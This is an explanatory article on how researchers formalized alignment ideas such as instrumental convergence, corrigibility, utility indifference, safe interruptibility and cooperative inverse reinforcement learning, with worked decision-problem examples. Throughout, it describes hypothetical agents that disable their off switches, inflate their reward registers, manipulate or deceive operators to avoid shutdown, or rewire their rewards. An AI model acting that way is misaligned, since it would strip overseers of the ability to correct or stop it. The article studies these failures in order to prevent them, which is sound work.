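# How university researchers formalized alignment ideas from MIRI and online forums

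## Which ideas were formalized, and what does formalizing them involve?

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Several of its central ideas first circulated outside university computer science. Between about 2008 and 2015, a few nonprofits and online writers argued, mostly in prose, that a capable AI agent would resist shutdown, gather power and exploit any flaw in its goal. University researchers, often working with people from those circles, later formalized these arguments, which means they restated them as definitions or models precise enough to prove things about.

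The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, originally to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's own account, its work on the mathematics of alignment dates to 2013–2018. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, and it closed in April 2024. LessWrong is a community blog that grew out of Yudkowsky's posts on reasoning, decision theory and AI. Its developers launched the AI Alignment Forum in 2018 to give technical alignment research a hub (Habryka, 2018, *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*). The computer scientist Stuart Russell has led the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, since it opened in 2016. Its stated aim is to reorient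 AI research towards "provably beneficial systems" (CHAI, 2022).

### The ideas in plain words

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. Later authors date the paper to 2008 because it was published in a conference volume that February. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) used a chess-playing robot as his main example.

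A chess robot that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal has reason to improve itself, because faster software will help in every future game. It also has reason to make its goal explicit and protect it, because a modification that changed the goal would be disastrous by the standard of the present one. It has reason to stop people from unplugging it, because it can't play chess once unplugged. And it has reason to seek space, time, matter and free energy, even if others need them, because these help with almost any goal. The same reasoning applies to any system that chooses actions this way, whether it is a neural network or a theorem prover.

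Omohundro added a claim about rationality from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep moving from city to city, wasting time and energy. A self-improving system would look for such circular preferences in itself and remove them unless doing so took too many resources. In the limit, he argued, it would act as an expected utility maximizer, which the worked example below explains.

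The self-protection step is short enough that Omohundro's nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends, as Omohundro (2016) reported in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. He also reported that adults at his lectures stood up red-faced to object.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals, because these raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom listed self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, technological perfection and resource acquisition. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People file tax returns for instrumental reasons, for example, without having a drive to do so.

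Bostrom also qualified his argument, noting that an agent might rewrite its own goals to win the trust of trading partners, and that an agent loses little by holding incoherent beliefs if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. But he did not think modest goals would make an agent safe. An agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check and recheck the count.

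An agent that has reason to protect its existence and its goal also has reason to resist operators who try to switch it off or correct it. Nate Soares and three colleagues at MIRI and FHI named the opposite disposition "corrigibility" in *Corrigibility* (2015). Correction matters because the goal may be wrong. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire, and Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues open *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) with that passage. They give the example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt, and so earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

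### A chess robot as a decision problem

Most of the formal papers use the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with five parts: states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. An MDP with three states can represent a version of Omohundro's robot.

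| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, switch works | Play | 1 | Same state (probability 0.9) or Off (0.1) |
| On, switch works | Disable the switch | 0 | On, switch disabled |
| On, switch disabled | Play | 1 | Same state |
| Off | None | 0 | Off |

The robot earns a reward of 1 for each game. After every game, if the switch still works, there is a one-in-ten chance that someone uses it, which turns the robot off permanently. The robot can also use one step to disable the switch, but it earns no reward for that step.

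A policy is a rule that determines which action an agent takes in each state. Only one state offers a choice, so there are two fixed policies: always play, or disable the switch and then play. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. A reward of 1 that arrives t steps from now is worth γ to the power t today. The value of a policy is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

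If γ = 0.9, the value V of always playing satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, because the robot gets 1 now and has a 0.9 probability of facing the same situation one step later. So V = 1/0.19, or about 5.3. If the robot disables the switch, it gets nothing now and 1 per step from then on, which is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. The optimal policy is therefore to disable the switch, even though the reward includes no term for survival.

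However, this result depends on the discount factor and the reward. With γ = 0.5, always playing is worth about 1.8 and disabling the switch is worth 1, so the short-sighted robot leaves the switch alone. The choice changes near γ = 0.76. If the robot instead received a reward of 1 for every step it spent off and 0 for playing chess, then at γ = 0.9 leaving the switch alone would be worth about 4.7 and disabling it would be worth 0.

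The same robot can illustrate a flawed goal. Omohundro imagined a register inside the machine that stores the number of games won. Suppose the reward is the increase in that register, and whenever the robot is on, it can also add 5 to the register without playing a game. While the off switch works, doing this carries a one-in-ten chance that someone then turns the robot off, just as playing a game does. At γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is to disable the switch and then inflate the register forever, without playing any chess. This policy has a value of 45. A proxy reward is a measurable score, like this register, that an agent optimizes in place of what its designers want.

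Philosophers and economists usually speak of utility instead of reward. For each option, an expected utility maximizer multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the largest total. If an outcome is the robot's whole history and its utility is the total discounted reward, an optimal policy is one that an expected utility maximizer would pick. Utility can also be defined in other ways. For example, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) score a history by its final state alone.

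### Definitions, theorems and referees

Defining something, proving something about it and getting the result past referees are separate achievements, and summaries of this literature often run them together.

A definition makes a claim precise enough to reason about, but writing one involves choices. The chess example assumes a one-in-ten chance that the switch is used, whether or not the robot is doing any harm. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead model an operator who uses the switch when the robot's plan is bad for her. A robot that aims to serve her but is unsure what she wants then does best to leave the switch alone. The two models give opposite answers to the same worry, and no proof can settle which better describes a real operator and a real machine.

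Stating a claim explicitly can also reveal an unstated step in the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help with many goals, and Goal Pursuit, the claim that many agents would pursue those things. Goal Realization can hold without Goal Pursuit because agents have several goals at once. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he still would not rob a bank. An argument for existential risk needs the even stronger claim that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. A theorem that establishes Goal Realization does not establish the other two claims.

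A theorem establishes that a conclusion follows from a model's assumptions in every case they cover. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe divided into regions, with an agent that has resources to spend across them. The agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions, and it is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes the sum. Such a region may still offer a "cheap lunch", a course of action that replaces whatever it uses and yields something new, as solar panels generate the energy that went into making them and then more. If a plan leaves the region unexploited but has enough idle resources to start the cheap lunch, the agent can add it without losing utility. Extra resources never lower utility in this model, and if they would raise it in another region, the agent has a positive reason to take them. If people live in the indifferent region, the agent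 has the same reason to take resources from them, which is Omohundro's worry.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the theorems are not difficult, and that the earlier intuitions are correct "at least insofar as these simple models apply to reality". Critics had replied that powerful agents would trade with people or leave them alone because resources are abundant elsewhere. In the model, an agent trades only as long as it gains more from trade than from force, and it has no reason to spare a region unless its utility depends on what happens there. Critics who disagree can now identify which of the model's assumptions fails. One candidate is the independence of the regions, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede is not entirely realistic.

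Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove more general results about MDPs in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study optimal policies as a stand-in for "highly intelligent agents" and leave extending the results to policies that real systems learn for future work.

Peer review establishes less than a proof does, since it shows only that a few specialists read the paper and judged it good enough for the venue. The paper need not contain any mathematics. Bostrom thanks three anonymous referees for their comments on his 2012 article in *Minds and Machines*, so the informal thesis went through review years before anyone published a theorem about it.

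Peer-reviewed papers can still contain errors. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, appeared in 2017 at IJCAI, a leading AI conference. In the copy they posted online, a formula for a robot that is certain of the human's preferences has its two cases swapped. As written, the formula implies that deferring to the human is never worse than the robot's best alternative, however irrational the human is. This contradicts the corollary that the formula is meant to prove. Swapping the cases back repairs the proof. Readers can quickly check both the error and the correction from the definitions.

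The founders of the AI Alignment Forum preferred a website to a journal because they expected "faster and more comprehensive forms of peer-review". In a later guide, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, they used "peer review" to mean users' ratings of posts. Only about 50 to 100 vetted members could post without a prior check. These members knew the subject well, but they had also chosen to work on it, and their approval carries less weight with outsiders than a conference's.

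### Who formalized what

Several of the ideas that university researchers formalized are older than the forums. Alan Turing, in a 1951 radio address, spoke of keeping machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, wrote in 1975 about the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. Marvin Minsky imagined a machine that turns the Earth into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Omohundro borrowed from expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already formalized in the 1940s.

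MIRI's staff also wrote mathematical papers. Besides the two that Soares co-wrote, Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposed an agent that chooses at random among the top-ranked actions in a trusted range, to guard against flawed goals. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, examines when an agent can be interrupted without distorting its final policy. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved theorems about agents and shutdown buttons.

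In the table, AAAI, IJCAI, UAI and NeurIPS (NIPS until 2018) are established AI and machine learning conferences. Their workshops usually review papers more lightly than the main programmes do.

| Idea | Earliest informal source | Formal work | Authors' institutions | Venue and year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents gather resources whatever their goals | Minsky's thought experiment; Omohundro, 2008 | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | UC Berkeley, MIRI | AAAI workshop, 2016 |
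| Most goals favour power and open options | Omohundro, 2008; Bostrom, 2012 | Turner and colleagues | Oregon State, Mississippi State, UC Berkeley | NeurIPS, 2021 |
| Agents resist correction | Omohundro, 2008 | Soares and colleagues, *Corrigibility* | MIRI, FHI | AAAI workshop, 2015 |
| Agents may learn to avoid interruption | Omohundro, 2008 | Orseau and Armstrong | Google DeepMind, FHI | UAI, 2016 |
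| People may need to switch a machine off | Turing, 1951 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off-switch game | UC Berkeley, OpenAI, International Computer Science Institute | IJCAI, 2017 |
| A machine may have the wrong purpose | Wiener, 1960 | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | UC Berkeley | NIPS, 2016 |
| Maximizing a flawed measure backfires | Kerr, 1975 | Taylor | MIRI | AAAI workshop, 2016 |
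| Rational agents maximize expected utility | None: the theory preceded Omohundro's use of it | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Institute for Advanced Study, Princeton | Book, 1944; proof added 1947 |
| Useful agents may not accept shutdown | Omohundro, 2008 | Thornley | Oxford | *Philosophical Studies*, 2024 |

Not all of the formal papers support the informal arguments. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) groups several of them by how people use them. Turner and colleagues' theorems support the argument that a dangerous agent would be hard to shut down, while both Hadfield-Menell papers and Orseau and Armstrong's paper support the argument that it need not be.

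## Can an agent be made indifferent to being interrupted?

The chess robot disables its switch because it expects more utility from running than from being off. Stuart Armstrong of FHI proposed removing that difference by compensating the agent for a shutdown. His paper *Utility indifference* (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI that planned to defect would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to do this, and the explosives would still work when someone needed them.

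Operators can't set the value of an explosion by hand, because they would have to know how much the AI expects from defection. Armstrong instead computes the correction from the AI's own utility function. Suppose the explosives go off if a random event X has outcome 1, and stay inert if it has outcome 0. Group together all the possible worlds that share a history up to X. Let U(1) be the average utility of the worlds in the group where X = 1, weighted by probability, and let U(0) be the average where X = 0. The new utility function leaves the X = 0 worlds alone and changes the utility u of each X = 1 world to:

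u − U(1) + U(0)

This subtracts the utility the agent expected from shutdown and adds the utility it expected from continuing. The new average over the X = 1 worlds is U(1) − U(1) + U(0) = U(0), so the agent expects the same utility from both outcomes.

If continuing is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, the agent gets a bonus of 8 on shutdown. Without the bonus, an agent that faces shutdown with probability p expects 10 − 8p, and would give up as much as 8p to make shutdown impossible. With the bonus, it expects 10 whatever p is. The bonus is the same however shutdown turns out, so it doesn't change which kind of shutdown the agent prefers. For example, if shutdown is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3, the bonus raises these values to 9 and 11.

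Armstrong recommends a quantum measurement for X, because its probability stays fixed whatever the agent does or learns. The probability that a person presses a button can change with both, which causes much of the later trouble. He also warns that a self-improving AI might keep the correction but change the rest of its utility function in ways that defeat the purpose. The LessWrong discussion *ai indifference through utility manipulation* compares the method with altering the AI's beliefs about X, which has the same effect but requires the AI to believe impossible things. The AI might work out why it believes them.

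### Why indifference is not enough

MIRI's *New paper* (2014) presented corrigibility as a new problem area, three months before the paper's AAAI workshop. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, list four things that a corrigible agent must do at a minimum:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
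3. It tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct or shut down the system, including any new agents that it creates.

They consider two quick fixes and reject both. Penalties for deception would leave the agent searching for forms of deception that the penalty's wording misses. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Making the agent uncertain about its goal doesn't help if the programmers got the rule for resolving the uncertainty wrong. An agent that must maximize people's internal satisfaction might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues later built the off-switch game on a more careful version of this idea.)

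Soares and colleagues then study shutdown alone, as a small test case. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. There are two utility functions: U_N, the programmers' first attempt to state their goals, which may be wrong, and U_S, which rewards shutting down. They must be combined so that the agent meets five requirements. It must shut down if someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, and have no incentive to cause it. It must build successors only if they also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it must maximize U_N.

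A fixed reward for shutting down fails in one of two ways. If it is too low, the agent will pay a cost to keep the programmers from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will pay a cost to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm them. Even a well-chosen reward can become wrong later, for instance if the agent wins a lottery and now expects much more from carrying on. So Soares and colleagues adapt Armstrong's correction and recompute it for each possible first action a:

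f(a) = (expected U_N if nobody presses) − (expected U_S if someone presses)

In the earlier example, this is 10 − 2 = 8. Since f depends only on the first action, it adds the same amount to every option for the second, so an agent that sees the button pressed still prefers to shut down. In *The Off-Switch Problem*, a University of Amsterdam lecture, Nalisnick explains that the method makes the agent indifferent to shutdown when it makes its first decision, but not when it makes its second.

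The correction causes a problem in the agent's first decision. It gives each first action the same value whether or not someone presses the button, and that value is the action's expected U_N if nobody presses it. The agent therefore behaves exactly like a U_N maximizer that is certain nobody will press the button.

Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that making the machines respond to a stop command lowers the agent's utility by 0.01, and that shutting down the agent while the machines are uncontrolled would be a disaster with a utility of −1,000.

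| Software | Value if nobody presses | Value of shutdown | Correction | Corrected value of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines obey the stop command | 9.99 | 2 | 7.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines ignore it | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the second option because the correction fully compensates it for the disaster. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that the agent will not accept even the smallest loss to keep its shutdown behaviour working, however bad the consequences of losing that behaviour.

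In the second failure, the agent watches a coin toss, and U_N is 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so its expected value is 5. The agent could also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. If the arm works, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected U_N given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm. In effect, it acts as if arranging to be shut down after tails could prevent tails. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle any mechanism that pressed the button after good news, and if programmers tended to shut it down after good news, it would have an incentive to change the programmers. Armstrong's 2010 construction prevents this by using an event whose probability the agent can't alter.

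Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the coin problem, with the agent asking what would happen if someone set the button's state from outside. Jessica Taylor proposed such a method in 2016, and Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, analyse it under the name causal indifference. The agent adds its expected normal utility if an outside intervention leaves the button unpressed to its expected shutdown utility if an outside intervention presses it. On the building site, obedient machines score 9.99 + 2 = 11.99 and uncontrolled ones score 10 − 1,000 = −990. The arm doesn't raise the score either, because holding the button unpressed doesn't change the coin. But the agent still has no incentive to tell people what they need to know to use the button well.

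The negative results of 2015 are therefore about one way of combining two utility functions. Soares and colleagues also raised questions that a better formula would not settle. One is how much of its resources an agent should devote to staying easy to shut down. If there is no limit, it might devote a large share to checking again and again that it can shut down. Another is whether an agent that is halfway through constructing a building when the signal comes should stop immediately, finish the building, or take it apart.

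### From a planner's incentives to a learner's bias

The agents in these models already know how the world works and plan accordingly, but a reinforcement learning agent learns a policy from rewards by trial and error. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied how interruptions affect such an agent. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes inside or earn more reward by carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it may learn to stay inside and sort. This can happen without any plan to avoid the person, because the interruptions have become part of the task the robot is learning.

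Orseau and Armstrong separate the two by modelling an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. Their scheme has three parts: a rule that determines when to interrupt the agent, a policy the agent follows while interrupted (such as stopping all motion), and a probability θ that the agent switches to this policy when the rule calls for it. θ rises towards 1 over time. It starts below 1 because an agent that people always stopped in the same place might never explore beyond it.

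The definition of safe interruptibility compares two values at each point in the interrupted agent's actual history. One is what an optimal policy would earn from then on if no further interruptions occurred. The other is what the agent's own underlying policy would earn under the same condition. The agent is safely interruptible if, for any interruption rule and any interruption policy, some schedule for θ that rises to 1 makes the gap between the two values shrink to zero. In a weaker version, only the running average of the gap has to shrink to zero.

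A two-state example shows how an agent can fail to be indifferent to interruptions. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent can stay in the first state and earn 0.9 per step, for a total of 1.8. It could earn 1 per step by visiting the second state, for a total of 2, but interruptions there force it to take an action that earns nothing. If the interruptions succeed at least half the time, the second plan is worth at most 1.75. An agent that maximizes its reward given the interruptions therefore stays in the first state forever, where it is never interrupted again and earns 0.2 less than the uninterrupted optimum.

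Whether a learning algorithm has this fault depends on one term in its update rule. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s. After an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves the estimate towards:

r + γ × (the highest Q in state s′)

The highest Q belongs to the best available next action, even if the agent then takes a different one. This makes Q-learning off-policy, meaning that it can learn the value of the optimal policy while the agent follows another. An interruption changes which entries in the table the agent updates, but not the values they move towards. As long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, its estimates converge on the values they would have reached without interruptions.

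Sarsa, another standard algorithm, updates its estimates using the Q-value of the next action the agent actually takes. If an interruption forces a poor action, the poor result lowers the estimate for the previous step. Sarsa therefore learns the value of the interrupted policy, and in the two-state example it settles in the first state. Orseau and Armstrong make a small change to fix this. The modified algorithm updates using an action drawn from its underlying policy, whatever the interruption made the agent do.

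These proofs assume a finite MDP in which the agent can get from any state to any other. For a much larger class of environments, Orseau and Armstrong consider idealized agents that no computer could run. The best known, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, plans optimally given a prior over all computable environments, but it does not explore enough to approach optimal behaviour in every environment. They instead use an agent by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that follows the optimal policy for the first environment on a list that fits its experience so far, and occasionally explores at random for a while. After making these periods of exploration more frequent, they prove that the agent meets the weaker definition in every computable deterministic environment. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would have to resist being shut down.

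The Q-learning theorem is a narrower counterexample than it sounds, because it assumes a machine that people stop and restart. A chess robot that learned in this way would value always playing at 10 and disabling the switch first at 9, so it would leave the switch alone. But the chess robot never comes back on after being switched off, which violates the theorem's assumption. An agent that acts as if no more interruptions are coming also has no reason to protect the switch. If removing the switch made its task slightly easier, the optimal uninterrupted policy would be to remove it.

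The change of setting also narrowed the problem. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has designed a correct reward function, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted a shutdown button because U_N might be wrong. Three of the four parts of corrigibility dropped out: honesty towards the programmers, repair of safety measures, and obedient successors. In *Interruptibility*, a wiki entry last edited in 2017, Yudkowsky called the paper groundbreaking but classed interruptibility as a subproblem of corrigibility. Philosophers narrowed the list in other ways. Thorstad drops the requirement that an agent never cause its own shutdown, because encouraging shutdown may be good when the agent's actions would otherwise end in catastrophe.

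### Learning from someone else's interruptions

Even safely interruptible algorithms can fail when several agents learn at once. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, and when it snows and Adam needs to slow down, he can't. Nobody interrupted Bob's car, so making each car safely interruptible on its own would not have prevented this.

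The 2016 definition does not carry over to two cars, because the best policy for each depends on what the other is doing. El Mhamdi and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL replace it with two conditions. First, interruptions must not stop the agents from exploring every state and action infinitely often. Second, the probability of each possible new estimate must not depend on θ, given the agents' current estimates, the state and the action.

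El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that Q-learning meets both conditions if every agent sees what all the others do and keeps a separate estimate for each combination of actions, as long as exploration fades slowly enough. If each agent sees only its own actions, the guarantee fails even in games with a single state, because the agents learn each other's interrupted behaviour as if it were normal. To fix this, the agents receive a signal whenever an interruption occurs and discard the affected observations before learning. Orseau and Armstrong had warned that deleting interrupted histories can itself bias a learner, so El Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that the remaining sequence has the same transition probabilities as one without interruptions. When several equilibria are possible, interruptions may still affect which one the agents settle into.

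### What it takes for a person to be in control

Neither line of work modelled the person's interests explicitly. Carey and Everitt, at Oxford and DeepMind, add them to the model. A person asks the agent to shut down or doesn't, the agent and any subagents shut down or don't, and the person gets some utility, with 0 as the neutral level. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if three conditions hold:

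- **Obedience:** if the person were made to request shutdown, the agent and its subagents would shut down with probability 1.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, continuing has a lower expected utility for them than shutdown. The agent must ensure that this stays true.
- **Caution:** shutting down has an expected utility of at least 0. Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

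Carey and Everitt prove that, on average, such an agent leaves the person no worse off than neutral. Whenever continuing looks worse than shutdown, a vigilant person asks for shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In every other case, continuing is at least as good as shutdown. Expected utility is therefore at least that of shutdown, which is 0 or more under the caution condition.

The definition restores some of what safe interruptibility left out, covering subagents and ruling out deceiving the person to avoid shutdown. It still permits manipulation that comes with large enough benefits. For example, a vigilant person would let an agent continue if it cured cancer but also manipulated them into giving it more computing power. Whether an agent is instructable also depends on the person operating it, so the same machine can be uninstructable under a careless operator.

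Carey and Everitt use the model to prove a version of an idea from an online discussion. In 2020, Alexander Turner suggested that people want corrigible agents because such an agent would not obstruct them even if their values changed, and Michael Dennis commented that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt show that an agent satisfies obedience and vigilance if and only if running it is at least as good for the person as shutting it down, under every change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant. This is not guaranteed for an agent that merely predicts correctly when it ought to shut down. They describe a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and shuts down at the right times while doing the opposite of what the user says. If that user came to care mainly about being obeyed, the chatbot would be worse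 for them than having none.

Utility indifference guarantees only a weaker form of instructability, and it needs extra assumptions to do so, including that the person stays vigilant. Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximizes reward subject to the three conditions, so it satisfies them by construction. But checking vigilance and caution requires the person's true utility function, and as they admit, a designer who had that function could tell the agent to maximize it.

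### One reward or five ranked ones

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes little progress on defining useful, corrigible goals since the 2015 workshop paper. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that designers have been looking in the wrong place. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, first proves that no single scalar reward can meet all five requirements of Soares and colleagues across a certain class of environments. The agent maximizes its expected discounted reward in a finite MDP whose state it may observe only in part. The environments have three special features:

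- An action OFF leads permanently to a state with reward 0.
- An action REWIRE replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any the environment normally offers.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

The proof is short. The agent won't choose OFF when it expects a positive total reward from continuing. It always prefers REWIRE to doing its task. If the only way to get a large enough reward involves a catastrophe, the optimal policy takes it.

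The theorem depends mostly on REWIRE, because a designer could deal with OFF alone by making rewards negative once someone has pressed the button, which would make shutting down the best option. The proof also assumes that the agent cares about whatever reward it will receive after the rewiring. An agent that judged the future by its present goal would have no such reason to rewire itself, which is Omohundro's argument for why agents protect their goals. The theorem therefore applies to agents that seek the reward signal itself, in worlds where they can seize it.

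Nayebi's alternative scores an assistant on five things in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The scores are weighted far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure higher on the list. If task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible penalty for an irreversible effect is 0.5, then weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 satisfy his conditions. In a one-round version of the off-switch game, the best policy is then always to wait for approval and never to lie. With these weights, if the combined error in learning the scores and planning with them is 0.01, the chance of a violation is at most 3.2%.

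The assistant still maximizes a single number, the weighted sum. It avoids the impossibility result because the one-round game contains no REWIRE action. It also asks permission before every action, and Thorstad would count the lost performance as part of the "safety tax" that he finds in other shutdown proposals. Obedience doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Nayebi describes an overseer who approves every request, including one for an action worth −2 when shutting down would be worth −1. He has to assume vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt do, to prove that people benefit on average.

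For an assistant that acts over many rounds, Nayebi keeps successors obedient by having each new agent inherit the same five scores. He proves that if someone tampers with a successor, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

The many-round guarantee also depends on the discount factor γ. Three safety margins, computed from the weights, must each exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest reward possible in one round. Nayebi notes that raising the top weight can achieve this for the first margin only if γ is below 1/2, and he recommends capping rewards otherwise. Without a cap, the third margin can meet the condition only if γ is below 1/9, because it is always smaller than the fourth weight and M is more than four times that weight. An agent that discounts the future so steeply hardly needs the scheme, because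 the chess robot leaves its switch alone at any γ below about 0.76.

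## How does cooperative inverse reinforcement learning define the alignment problem?

Carey and Everitt's algorithm requires the person's true utility function, which no designer knows how to write down. A machine might instead infer it from the person's behaviour, and the usual method is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An IRL algorithm takes behaviour and searches for a reward function that the behaviour maximizes, which is the inverse of planning behaviour from a known reward function. Stuart Russell described the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the algorithm needs a way to choose among them or weigh them by probability.

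This suggests a simple plan for alignment: the robot watches a person, infers her reward function and maximizes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws. One is that the robot would adopt her reward function as its own, so if her behaviour in the morning revealed a desire for coffee, the robot would try to get coffee for itself. Designers can fix this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximizing the person's reward and having it treat her behaviour as evidence of what that reward is.

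The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does her task as efficiently as she can, as if nobody were watching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps and show where the spare coffee is. A good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does and try making a cup, even if it turned out badly. Standard IRL doesn't account for this kind of teaching or learning.

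### A game in which one player knows the goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore model alignment as a game, called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. CIRL is the simplest kind of assistance game, a game in which a human and a machine share the human's reward function but only the human knows it. Formally, a CIRL game is a tuple ⟨S, {A_H, A_R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. The right-hand column of the table shows what each element stands for in their main example, in which a robot helps someone make office supplies.

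| Element | Meaning | Office-supplies example |
|---|---|---|
| S | World states, which both players see | The stock of paperclips and staples, and the round number |
| A_H | The human's actions | Make two paperclips, two staples or one of each |
| A_R | The robot's actions | Make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The new items join the stock and the next round begins |
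| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ, which only the human sees | Any number from 0 to 1 |
| R | The reward for a given state, pair of actions and θ | θ for each paperclip and 1 − θ for each staple |
| P₀ | The joint probability distribution of the starting state and θ | No stock, and every θ equally likely |
| γ | The discount factor | 1, so later items count in full |

The game begins with a random draw from P₀. The human sees θ, while the robot knows only how likely each value was. At every step both players see the state, choose an action, observe each other's choice and receive the reward. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. The human has reason to teach and the robot to learn, even without a separate reward for doing so, because a better-informed robot earns more for both. The same kind of uncertainty can lead the robot in the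 off-switch game to leave its switch alone.

In economics, a principal such as an employer has to offer incentives to an agent who has desires of their own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that an artificial agent has no such desires, and that misalignment comes entirely from the robot's lack of information about the right reward function. This is a strong assumption, because CIRL specifies what a well-aligned robot would maximize but takes for granted that someone can build a robot that maximizes it.

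### Why the human should teach

In the office-supplies game, the human makes two items and the robot then makes a much larger batch. The robot gets no more information after that, so it does best to act as if θ equals its mean estimate. A batch of 90 paperclips is worth 90θ, and a mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is. The robot should therefore specialize in paperclips only if its mean estimate of θ is above 5/9, and in staples only if it is below 4/9.

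Suppose the human ignores the robot and makes whatever is worth most to her. She makes two paperclips if θ is above 1/2 and two staples if it is below. A robot that sees two paperclips infers that θ lies between 1/2 and 1, with a mean of 3/4, and makes 90 more paperclips. Together they make 92 of whichever item she prefers. The larger of θ and 1 − θ averages 3/4, so the expected total is 92 × 3/4 = 69.

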